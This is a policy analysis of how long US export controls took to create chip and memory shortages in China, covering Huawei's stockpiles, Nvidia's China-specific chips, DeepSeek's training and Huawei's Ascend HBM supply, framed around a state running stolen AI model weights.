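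Because of the listing, Jinhua lost several years of output and stayed a generation behind, but it survived. Huawei was willing to support a restart because by 2022 it had supply problems too.

### Huawei's first year on the list

Huawei was listed in May 2019 (JD Supra, 2020). A temporary general licence let US companies continue certain dealings with Huawei, and BIS extended it several times, finally to August 2020. The listing had little effect on Huawei's sales in 2019. Fortune (2021) reports revenue growth of 19.5 per cent in 2018 and 19.1 per cent in 2019, although net profit growth fell from 25.1 to 5.6 per cent.

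The main reason was that Huawei did not depend on American factories for its most important chips. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designed the processors for Huawei's phones (the Kirin line) and the chips for its mobile-network base stations, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. US export law applies to US goods, and for most purposes a wafer shipped from Taiwan to China did not count as one.

In May 2020 BIS changed that by widening the foreign direct product rule. The rule treats an object made abroad as subject to US export law if it is the direct product of certain US technology, software or equipment, even when the object itself has never been in the United States. Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) applied it to companies that carry a special footnote on the Entity List, and gave that footnote to Huawei and its listed affiliates. A foreign manufacturer then had to apply for a licence if three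 things were true:

- Huawei or a listed affiliate had designed the chip.
- The factory used certain chipmaking equipment on the US control list, wherever the factory stood.
- The manufacturer knew, or had reason to know, that the chip was going to Huawei.

Fraser-Reid (2020) gives chipsets made to HiSilicon's specifications as an example. Because TSMC's production lines contain American tools, the rule covered nearly everything TSMC made for Huawei. It also covered chip designs that HiSilicon produced with controlled US software.

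Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap in August 2020. Fortune (2020) describes the revised rule as a ban on sales to Huawei by any chipmaker that relies on US technology. The rule also ended the temporary general licence, according to a newsletter summary of the BIS announcement.

### Four months to fill the warehouse

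The May rule took effect at once for new orders, but chips already in production could ship until 14 September, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2020). TSMC kept to both dates. Frumusanu (2020), in *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September*, reported that the company had accepted no new orders from Huawei since 15 May. Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, said in August that the current generation of high-end Kirin chips might be the last, according to Converge Digest's *Huawei expects production of its Kirin 5G silicon to end* (2020).

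Analysts told the South China Morning Post that Huawei's immediate task was to use the 120 days to stock up, as it had done after the 2019 listing. Caixin's *Huawei Has a Sanction-Proof Pile of Processors, but They Won’t Last Long* (2020) reported in June that the company had already been storing its own chips for a long time and had enough to last at least until the end of the year. CnTechPost's *TSMC reportedly helped Huawei stockpile 2 million 5G base station chips* (2020), which relays a Bloomberg report, adds that TSMC had been expanding production of Huawei's main 5G base-station chip since late 2019, months before the new rule. By September it had delivered more than two million, enough to last at least through 2021.

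Phone processors were scarcer. A telecoms expert quoted in the Chinese newspaper Global Times estimated that Huawei had about 10 million of the new Kirin 9000, or roughly half a year of shipments. PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind* reported an unconfirmed leak that Huawei had ordered 15 million and TSMC had managed to deliver only about 8.8 million before the deadline. At the expert's rate of some 1.7 million a month, 8.8 million chips would last a little over five months, and the full order would last nine. Peter Richardson, an analyst at the market-research firm Counterpoint, pointed out that the 10 million estimate depended on Huawei having every other part it needed for the phones.

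### When Huawei's sales fell

Huawei's revenue fell 11 per cent in the last quarter of 2020 from a year earlier, to $33.5 billion, though it grew 3.8 per cent over the whole year. *Huawei’s plan to stockpile chips didn’t pay off* (Barrett, 2021) reports that Ken Hu, the company's rotating chairman, blamed a chip shortage for the damage to its phone business. Phones had brought in more than half of Huawei's revenue in the previous two years, according to Light Reading's *Huawei will run out of smartphone chips early next year*, so a fall in phone sales hurt the whole company.

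Revenue therefore fell while Huawei still had chips in stock. A company that expects no more deliveries has good reason to ration what it has. The 2019 listing had also left Huawei's new phones without Google's apps, and Richardson expected most Mate 40s to sell in China for that reason, so the chip rule cannot account for all of the 11 per cent fall.

Nobody outside the company knew exactly when the phone chips would run out. Yu had not said how many were left. Counterpoint's forecast in October 2020 was March or April 2021, and at the end of March 2021 one of its analysts expected the stock to run out in that quarter or the next. The length of the lag depends on which of the three US actions starts the clock:

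| Clock starts | Months until quarterly revenue fell | Months until the forecast end of phone chips |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List, May 2019 | 17–19 | 22–25 |
| Foreign direct product rule, 15 May 2020 | 5–7 | 10–13 |
| Last TSMC deliveries, 14 September 2020 | 1–3 | 6–9 |

The middle row is the fairest measure of the lag, because the May 2020 rule was the first restriction that stopped TSMC from accepting Huawei's orders. But Huawei had used the previous year to prepare, and much of the delay that followed came from the rule's transition period, which allowed four months to finish existing orders. Without those months, Huawei would probably have had few Kirin 9000 chips, because the phone they were meant for did not go on sale until the autumn.

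Huawei also used some of the stored chips in a later laptop. In *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop*, the analysis firm TechInsights identified a TSMC-made processor packaged in week 35 of 2020, about two weeks before the deadline.

In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made in China. That was 35 months after TSMC's last deliveries and more than two years after Huawei's stock had been forecast to run out. Lower nanometre numbers denote newer generations of manufacturing. TSMC had made the Kirin 9000 on a 5-nanometre process, so Huawei's domestic chip was a generation behind the one it had lost three years earlier. SMIC made the domestic chip with tools it already had or could still buy.

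### Why Jinhua stopped sooner

The most important difference is that Huawei needed finished chips, which can be stored for years, while Jinhua needed visiting engineers to install and tune its machines. Jinhua had some warning too. Taiwan indicted its partner 14 months before the listing, and Applied Materials was still shipping components to Jinhua on 20 September 2018. A larger stock of chemicals and spare parts might have kept the pilot line running longer, but Jinhua could not have raised output twelvefold without the people and machines that left in the first week.

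Huawei's money also gave it more time than Jinhua had. Huawei took in $136.7 billion in 2020 and could pay for two million chips that it would not use for a year, while Jinhua had a $6 billion plant paid for by the state and hardly any product to sell. But Huawei could not buy from another supplier as good as TSMC at any price, because the August rule covered every advanced foundry that used American tools.

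A state that wanted to run a stolen model in 2026 would be in Huawei's position, because its developers have had years of warning, own data centres that run without foreign engineers on site, and already get chips from SMIC. A lag as short as Jinhua's five months is plausible only for a new facility that cannot yet run without its suppliers' staff.

### Phones as a guide to AI computing power

Huawei's phone business shows how long an inflow of chips can continue after a ban, but it is little evidence of what happens to chips already installed. Each phone Huawei sells uses up a processor, so sales collapse when its stockpile runs out, whereas a data centre keeps its chips.

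The base-station chips are a closer parallel to AI chips, although the public evidence on them is thinner. Like AI servers, network equipment sells in smaller numbers than phones and stays in service for years. A stock of two million base-station chips lasted at least 15 months after the last delivery, while phone processors lasted about half as long, according to forecasts. A buyer of AI chips with similar notice might have enough stock to last closer to 15 months.

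Phone sales also describe only one company, while the question after a theft concerns a whole country. Chinese customers who could not get a Huawei phone bought another brand, and the country did not run short of phones. If the United States listed one Chinese AI developer, its rivals could likewise serve its users. A national chip ban would restrict every Chinese developer, leaving only smugglers and domestic factories as suppliers.

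The recovery in 2023 is the least transferable part of the story, because phone processors are much easier to make than AI chips. If defects land at random on a wafer with an average density $D$ per square centimetre, the chance that a die of area $A$ has none is

$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

At an illustrative density of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 82 per cent of phone processors measuring about one square centimetre would have no defects, compared with 20 per cent of dies measuring eight square centimetres, roughly the size of the H100's. Designers save many flawed dies by switching off the damaged parts, so the real gap is smaller. Even so, a new production line can be good enough for phones well before it is good enough for AI chips. Huawei's AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which phones do not use and no Chinese manufacturer yet makes in volume.

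## Nvidia's chips for China: the restrictions of 2022, 2023 and 2025

Huawei lost TSMC as a supplier in 2020 and could not replace it. Chinese buyers of AI chips could still buy from Nvidia, because until April 2025 it was able to design a weaker chip for them that complied with each new American restriction. Legal sales therefore continued through two rounds of controls, which makes a shortage of AI chips much harder to date than the shortage that affected Huawei's phones.

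### A new chip for each rule

The October 2022 rule restricted chips based on their arithmetic speed and how fast they exchange data with other chips. It barred Nvidia's A100 and the newer H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the originals but had slower links to other chips. Slow links matter most when thousands of chips train one model together.

Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the following year, by ChinaTalk's count. Together those chips equal about 155,000 H100e, compared with about 62,000 for all the A100s China had bought in the previous two years. In the first year of the ban, China therefore legally bought computing power at roughly five times its earlier annual rate. Demand for AI chips was surging everywhere, so the ban may still have kept purchases lower than they would otherwise have been.

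BIS barred the A800 and H800 in October 2023 by setting a much stricter limit on arithmetic. Its measure, total processing performance, multiplies a chip's operations per second (in trillions) by the number of bits in each operation. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, work the figure out for the RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games:

$$330.3 \times 16 \approx 5{,}285$$

This exceeded the limit of 4,800, so Nvidia brought out a slightly slower card, the 4090D, for China. For data centres it designed the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has a large and fast memory. A chip running a language model has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly as it produces text, so memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does. The new rule therefore still allowed Nvidia to sell China a chip well suited to running a stolen model.

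China bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence to export them. China also bought about 32,500 of AMD's equivalent, the MI308X.

| Date | Change | What Chinese customers could still buy | What they bought before the next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS bars the A100 and H100 | A800, H800 | 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s |
| October 2023 | BIS bars the A800 and H800 | H20 | 1.5 million H20s |
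| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence | Weaker graphics cards | Few at first |
| July 2025 | Washington promises H20 licences | H20 | Few, because Beijing refused imports |
| January 2026 | BIS reviews H200 exports case by case | H200 | About 10,000 each for several firms, with some 600,000 more in Hong Kong |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping the H200 | Weaker graphics cards | Orders for over 6 million, with deliveries due from early 2027 |

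The H20s and MI308Xs add up to about 245,000 H100e, or about 163,000 a year over the 18 months between the 2023 and 2025 rules. That is slightly more than in the year of the A800 and H800. On these figures, the processing power China legally imported each year did not fall until thirty months after the 2022 rule, and the amount of fast memory it imported probably grew. China still lost ground to other countries, whose purchases rose several times over in the same period.

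The unit counts are disputed. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, put sales of A800s and H800s at 790,000, more than three times ChinaTalk's total. If the mix of the two chips was the same as in ChinaTalk's count, those sales would come to roughly 510,000 H100e, and the October 2023 rule would have cut China's legal inflow by about two-thirds at once. On ChinaTalk's count, the rule would have hardly reduced China's purchases at all. ChinaTalk's count seems safer, since it rests on the sellers' own accounts, while Harithas took his figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis and included projected deliveries.

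### Permission from Washington, refusal from Beijing

The H20 restriction lasted about three months. In July 2025 the US government said it would grant licences, but by then the Chinese government was discouraging purchases. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in December 2025, McGuire called Beijing's refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. He reasoned that any American chips would have helped Chinese firms because domestic factories made so few.

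On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory and more than six times the processing power of the H20. BIS published the rule in January 2026, replacing its presumption of refusal with a review of each application. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold to US customers for domestic use, independent US laboratories had to test the chips, and chips entering the United States bound for China faced a 25 per cent tariff. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

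Beijing did not respond by approving purchases of H200s, and Chinese orders were still unconfirmed when ChinaTalk compiled its inventory in 2026. In July the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could have a limited number for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for running models.

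In early November, people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each over the previous few months, and small quantities had entered mainland China by indirect routes.

The estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of sales to China for all licensed Hopper chips, including the H200, in the quarter ending 25 October. That is $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips. Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, a much weaker card, sells for about $11,400, and at that price $2.4 billion would buy only about 210,000 chips. Either Nvidia booked many of the sales in other quarters, or it had not yet been paid for many of the chips, or the estimate is too high.

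On 17 November, a day after BIS released its rule on rented computing power, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She did not give a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Jensen Huang, the strongest advocate of sales to China, had resigned as chief executive earlier that month and returned on 23 November, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026). It is unclear whether his return will revive the shipments. President Trump has said that he wants to sell China only less advanced chips. Asked about that remark, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that China had already made its position clear, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after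 Trump's chip remarks*.

The H200 case weakens McGuire's reading of Beijing's motives, because the Chinese government obtained the better chip and still kept most of the supply out. It may have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the Trump administration never agreed to sell. The reports suggest, more simply, that Beijing wanted to protect the market for Chinese processors and to let in foreign chips only for training.

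The H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong would complicate any American response to a theft. By arithmetic speed, the 600,000 chips equal about 600,000 H100e, more than the 460,000 H100e that China has legally imported. If Chinese buyers already own the chips, a ban on new sales would come too late, and Beijing could reverse its position on imports and admit them. It might well do so if it had just acquired the weights of a leading American model and needed hardware to run it.

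### DeepSeek V3, fourteen months after the ban

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, about 14 months after BIS barred exports to China of the H800 chips used to train it. The model came close to the best American ones, and many commentators took it as proof that the controls had failed. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about eight weeks, not counting earlier research and experiments.

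Those 2,048 chips are less than 2 per cent of the H800s that China bought legally. A company that had its cluster running before October 2023 could have trained V3 at any time afterwards, and the release date depended more on its research than on the export rules. The lag is therefore at least fourteen months, and for a model of that size it could last as long as the chips do.

A fixed stock becomes a constraint when the developer wants to train something much bigger. McGuire notes that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. Suppose a developer can put $N$ chips of one type on a single run, its last run needed $n$ of them, and the computing power it wants grows by a factor of $g$ each year. If every run takes the same number of weeks, the stock suffices for another

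$$t = \frac{\ln (N/n)}{\ln g}$$

years. With 10,000 H800s, a developer that started from V3's 2,048 and grew at 4.2 times a year would reach its limit after about 13 months. With all 116,000 H800s in China it would have almost three years. Longer runs and better algorithms would extend both periods. But a developer's lag evidently depends on how much larger its stock is than its last project, and the national total matters less.

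Few public statements show which developers have reached that limit. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng complained about the chip embargo before V3 came out, so the company already felt a shortage while training on chips it had bought legally. McGuire reports that DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in its December 2025 paper on V3.2. DeepSeek has some interest in stressing how little hardware it has, because it competes with far richer American rivals, but its complaint has been consistent.

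Evidence that the restrictions affected releases in 2025 and 2026 is thinner still. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei hardware in 2025 may have delayed it, and with enough Nvidia chips it would have had less reason to try. But official encouragement to use Chinese chips may have been enough to make it try anyway. The H20 restriction also did not stop DeepSeek from releasing models, since V3.2 appeared eight months later.

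### When the shortage began to show

Orders and prices are a better guide to the timing of the shortage than model releases are. In mid-2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 6000D, a graphics card slowed down to satisfy the US limits. Large Chinese technology companies showed little interest because they thought it was expensive for its performance and hoped that Washington would soon allow something better.

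According to three sources cited in *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, Chinese companies were rushing by October 2026 to order the RTX PRO 5500, which performs about as well as the RTX 6000D. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million, mostly to run models, and Chinese orders as a whole exceeded 6 million. Nvidia warned its partners that they might get only 5 to 10 per cent of what they had asked for. The market price of the discontinued RTX 6000D had doubled.

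The price of better hardware rose faster. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China at the end of October 2026, roughly three times as much as a year earlier, according to one of the sources in CNA's report. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China at all, cost more than 20 million yuan.

These reports suggest that a serious shortage developed between late 2025 and October 2026, roughly 6 to 18 months after the H20 restriction. This fits Grunewald's figure of 6 to 12 months for buying and installing chips, and Huawei's experience after the 2020 rule. But the estimate relies on unofficial prices and anonymous sources, and several other things happened in the same months.

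Demand for running AI models grew quickly, which would have raised prices even with a steady supply. Nvidia also plans to give most of its 2027 TSMC capacity to Rubin, its newest generation of chips, so Chinese buyers would struggle to get all the RTX PRO 5500s they want even without American rules. Beijing was keeping out H200s that would have eased the shortage. An Nvidia spokesperson blamed the company's losses in China on both "outdated US export controls" and China's own limits on American imports. The spokesperson had a commercial reason to say so, but the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong support the point about China's limits.

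Buying ahead also makes it harder to tell when the lag starts. Gupta and colleagues wrote in November 2024 that the H20 was already being discussed as the next target, so Chinese companies probably bought some of their H20s for later use and kept installing them after April 2025. Early purchases also inflate the figures from just before a rule, so comparing the months before and after it exaggerates the fall in supply. Smuggling distorts the comparison in the other direction, and ChinaTalk expects that the H20 restriction pushed some buyers into the illegal market.

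Nvidia's earlier sales give only a rough idea of what China would have bought without the controls. McGuire writes that the company used to earn 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China, whereas the 460,000 H100e of legal imports are about 2.3 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of the world total. These percentages measure different things, because Nvidia's revenue includes products other than AI chips and the world total includes chips that Google and others make for themselves. American companies also increased their spending on data centres far more than Chinese ones did, and some of that difference would have arisen without the controls. But these factors probably do not fully explain a tenfold gap.

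### Whether the controls worked

Shortly before V3 appeared, Gupta and colleagues argued that the controls were failing. Their main evidence was Hunyuan-Large, an open model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent stated that it had trained the model on H20s, which could legally be sold to China at the time. Its software spread the model's weights across many chips and used 16-bit numbers to save memory and time. The model was also a mixture of experts, a design in which only some of a model's specialised parts work on any given input. Gupta and colleagues concluded that better software was overcoming limits on hardware, and that each new threshold would prompt manufacturers to design another chip just below it.

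They also checked Tencent's code for signs of which chips it used. The training scripts relied on a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100 generation, and a form of direct data transfer that Nvidia restricts to data-centre products. These features ruled out AMD chips, older Nvidia chips and gaming cards. The three acknowledge that they could not tell from the code whether the chips were H20s, A100s or H100s. The claim that Tencent used H20s therefore depends on Tencent's own statement, and other Tencent projects that year openly used A100s and H100s.

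The prediction about new chips has held up well, and the RTX 6000D and RTX PRO 5500 fit it exactly. The argument about software is weaker, because most of the techniques are available to everyone. Google introduced the 16-bit format, and Microsoft wrote the library that Tencent used to spread its model across chips. Greater efficiency lets a Chinese company do more with its hardware, but it does not necessarily narrow the gap, because American developers can apply the same methods to much larger fleets of chips. Gupta and colleagues also compared Hunyuan-Large mainly with other open models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, which were not the strongest American systems.

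*Whack-a-Chip* probably underestimates how much the H20 held Tencent back. It puts the chip's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, but ChinaTalk's and McGuire's figures both imply that the H20's arithmetic is only about a sixth as fast. Training on H20s is therefore possible but requires several times as many chips as training on H100s, which makes Tencent's achievement more impressive and the control a greater burden on Chinese developers than the paper suggests.

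McGuire disputed the claim that the controls had failed by comparing total computing power. Even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, it would produce only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power that year, and 2 per cent by 2027. This comparison reflects China's ability to replace Nvidia, which depends largely on controls on chipmaking tools, more than the effect of the rules on finished chips. But it does show why losing Nvidia's chips would hurt China. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could make until 2028 or 2029. Far fewer have arrived, partly because of Beijing's restrictions, so China has given up much of a gain that Washington was willing to allow.

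Harithas's conclusion was more mixed. He projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million, not counting smuggled chips. But he thought a government could make up for having fewer chips by concentrating them. He estimated that China could already assemble a cluster of 100,000 chips, as large as the biggest in the United States at the time, and could keep pace for a while as American clusters grew to several hundred thousand. He expected this approach to fail around 2030, when a single leading model might need millions of chips.

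His near-term optimism about China depends on the disputed chip counts. By ChinaTalk's figures, a cluster of 300,000 H100e would take about two-thirds of the computing power China has legally imported, and companies would have to give up chips already serving customers. Beijing could order that for a national project, but it would do serious harm to the rest of China's AI industry.

The two sides mostly measure different things. Gupta and colleagues ask whether a Chinese company can train a strong model, and several clearly can. McGuire asks how much computing power China has in total, and it has much less than it would probably have bought without the restrictions. A state holding stolen weights already has the strong model, so its problem is the shortage of computing power that McGuire describes.

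## Foreign dies and memory for Huawei's AI chips, 2024–2026

Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips mostly turn to Huawei's Ascend series, and until recently much of each Ascend chip was foreign. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, combines two logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. A teardown found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, both South Korean. Huawei had bought the dies through front companies and the memory through Chinese intermediaries, and both supplies shrank sharply in late 2024. Huawei still shipped more AI chips in 2025 than in 2024 because it had stockpiled dies and memory, as it had stockpiled phone processors in 2020.

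### Dies that TSMC made for another customer

The 2020 rules barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a licence, so Huawei ordered them under other names, including that of Sophgo, a Chinese firm. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that reverse engineering showed Sophgo's dies matched those in the Ascend 910B, the 910C's predecessor. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities. It says it followed the rules, but it may be fined more than $1 billion.

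Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers through front companies. Blablová and Rahman estimated in July 2025 that TSMC had made over 2 million dies for these companies. In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

That was enough for two years of production. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. A 910B needs one die and a 910C two, so the two years required about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. In September 2025 they expected this "die bank" to run out within nine months, but they did not expect that to hold Huawei back, because SMIC could by then make enough dies.

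Losing TSMC affected the design of Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950. Its dies measure about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 for each of the 910C's two dies. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because SMIC's process leaves more defects than TSMC's. At the illustrative defect density used earlier for phone processors, 26 per cent of the larger dies would be free of defects, compared with 45 per cent of the smaller ones.

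### Seven million stacks in a month

BIS announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung had largely failed to sell its HBM to Western AI chip designers, and according to Patel and colleagues it shipped as much as it could to Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks from all suppliers, including 11.4 million from Samsung, which shipped 7 million of them in the four weeks between the announcement and the deadline.

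Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, give the same total but attribute all of it to Samsung, with 6 million stacks before the announcement and 7 million after it. The agreement is probably weak confirmation, since both accounts seem to rely on SemiAnalysis's work. Grunewald and Akula add that the US government had been signalling the controls for nine months, and they value the last 7 million stacks at more than $1 billion.

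### How long the memory lasted

Epoch AI estimated how much of the stockpile remained at the start of 2026, assuming that Huawei received 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks and that 80 per cent of packages worked. The other figures follow from each chip's memory capacity, at 16 gigabytes per stack.

| Step | Stacks |
|---|---|
| China's stockpile before the controls | 13 million |
| Huawei's share (80%) | 10.4 million |
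| Used for 300,000 910Bs, four stacks each, including failed packages | 1.5 million |
| Used for 610,000 910Cs, eight stacks each, including failed packages | 6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |
| Working 910Cs that Huawei could still build | 280,000 chips |

Smuggled memory probably extended the supply. Epoch AI estimates that HBM smuggled in 2025 replaced enough of the stockpile to build another 150,000 910Cs in 2026, bringing the total to 430,000. It inferred the amount smuggled from unusually high revenues at two distributors of Samsung products, CoAsia and Faraday, and assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte. At that price, the memory for 150,000 chips would cost about $360 million. Epoch AI calls its estimate of the smuggling highly speculative.

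The 280,000 is also fragile, because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Let $s$ be Huawei's share of the stockpile and $y$ the fraction of packages that work. The 910Cs that Huawei could still build at the start of 2026, in millions, are then

$$C = \frac{13\,s\,y}{8} - 0.76$$

where 0.76 million is the number of 910Cs that would contain as much memory as all the chips already finished. Epoch AI's values give 0.28 million. If either $s$ or $y$ were 0.7 instead of 0.8, only 150,000 chips would remain, and if either were 0.9 there would be 410,000.

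Huawei was making roughly 50,000 910Cs a month in 2025. At that rate, enough memory for 280,000 chips would last until June 2026, and enough for 430,000 until September. Epoch AI assumes only that Huawei uses up the stockpile sometime in 2026. The lag from the compliance date is therefore about 18 to 24 months.

Much of that delay came from the four-week grace period. If BIS had enforced the rule on the day it announced it, China would have had 6 million stacks instead of 13 million. Huawei's share would have covered its 910Bs and about 330,000 910Cs, and the memory would have run out around the middle of 2025. On these assumptions, the grace period allowed Huawei about eleven more months of production.

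Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out sooner, by the end of 2025. Their production figures for 2024 and 2025 imply that Huawei used about 9.8 million stacks, again assuming that a fifth of packages failed. That is nearly all of the 10.4 million stacks that Epoch AI allots to Huawei. Epoch AI subtracts only the memory used in chips made from late 2024 onwards, which seems more reasonable because Huawei must have built many of its 2024 chips with memory it had bought earlier.

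Lower estimates of Huawei's output also suggest that its memory would run out in 2026. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by IEEE ComSoc, an engineering society's blog, Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. If Huawei made only 300,000 in 2025, it would have started 2026 with enough memory for about 590,000 more and, at the planned rate, run out at the end of the year.

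The memory shortage may have reduced Huawei's output well before the stockpile ran out. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could have made 1,175,000 Ascends in 2025, instead of 805,000, if it had had memory for every available die. By the definition of lag used here, the control would then have begun to work within a year, and the loss would become large once the stockpile ran out. However, the higher figure depends on uncertain estimates of SMIC's output, and Patel and colleagues argue for stricter controls.

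### Signs that the stockpile has run out

By late 2026 there were several indirect signs that the stockpile had run out, though nobody outside Huawei has reported seeing it empty. In late August, about 20 months after the controls took full effect, Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that buyers could no longer get the 910C. By September the price of a 910C board had risen to more than 110,000 yuan, from about 90,000 at the start of the year, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. Huawei had also raised the quoted price of its newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, by 20 to 50 per cent in two months.

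In November, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own HBM. Huawei's next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, would largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory. A broker in Shenzhen said one unit of HBM3E, a recent generation of the memory, cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier.

The request to customers is weaker evidence than it looks. The stockpile is mostly HBM2E, an older generation that fits the 910C but not the 950DT and would be of little use in a 960DT. Huawei could therefore be short of HBM3E while it still had HBM2E in stock. Prices could also have risen because HBM is scarce worldwide and Chinese demand for computing power is growing, as the price of H200 servers shows.

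The 910C is more informative because it is the chip that uses the stockpile. A shortage of 910Cs in August fits Epoch AI's estimate well, though strong demand could also have caused it while Huawei was still making the chip. Huawei had probably used up all or nearly all of the memory by the autumn of 2026.

The foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that still reaches China is smuggled. American rules restrict HBM sold on its own, but they treat a finished package as a processor and limit it by the processor's performance. One smuggler reportedly designs processors too weak for any data centre. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them, and the packages go to Hong Kong. Couriers then carry them across the border in luggage and car boots, and technicians melt the solder to recover the memory, breaking many stacks in the process. Stan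 quotes TechRadar's objection that the report of this scheme relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes or seizures. Samsung and SK Hynix say that they comply with the export rules.

### Chips designed around the shortage

Huawei planned for the shortage when it designed the Ascend 950, which it sells in two versions with the same logic dies but different memory. The memory differs because a language model answers a request in two stages with different needs. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole input at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little traffic to and from memory. In the second, decode, it writes the answer piece by piece, which depends most on fast memory.

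The 950PR, for prefill, moves 1.6 terabytes a second to and from memory, half as much as the 910C. Epoch AI believes it uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones and laptops, which CXMT already made in large quantities in early 2026. In what appears to be a photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the dies to be HBM. Huawei and Tom's Hardware both call it HBM, but no one has said who makes it. The 950DT, for decode, reaches 4 terabytes a second and needs real HBM.

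Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected the same number. The H100e column below gives Epoch AI's unit counts in H100 equivalents, based on each chip's arithmetic speed.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100e | Memory speed per chip (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 | 1.6 |
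| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpile and 2025 smuggling | 330,000 | 3.2 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 | 4.0 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 | 4.0 |

Epoch AI's total is 880,000 H100e, slightly more than the sum of the rounded rows. Nvidia would produce 5.9 million chips totalling 23 million H100e in the same year, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. At the high end of Epoch AI's range, it would be 6 per cent.

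About two-fifths of the computing power Huawei produces in 2026 therefore depends on foreign memory. Without it, Huawei would make about 500,000 H100e a year, roughly what it made in 2025. The one-year example earlier assumed that Chinese factories would add 880,000 H100e after a cut-off. If they added only 500,000, and 9 per cent of chips retired each year, the stock inside China would still grow from 1.8 million to about 2.1 million, rather than to 2.5 million.

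### How much memory China can make itself

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is the main domestic source of HBM. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that CXMT used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI bases its forecast on these numbers and adds a five-month delay between the start of a memory wafer and the finished AI chip.

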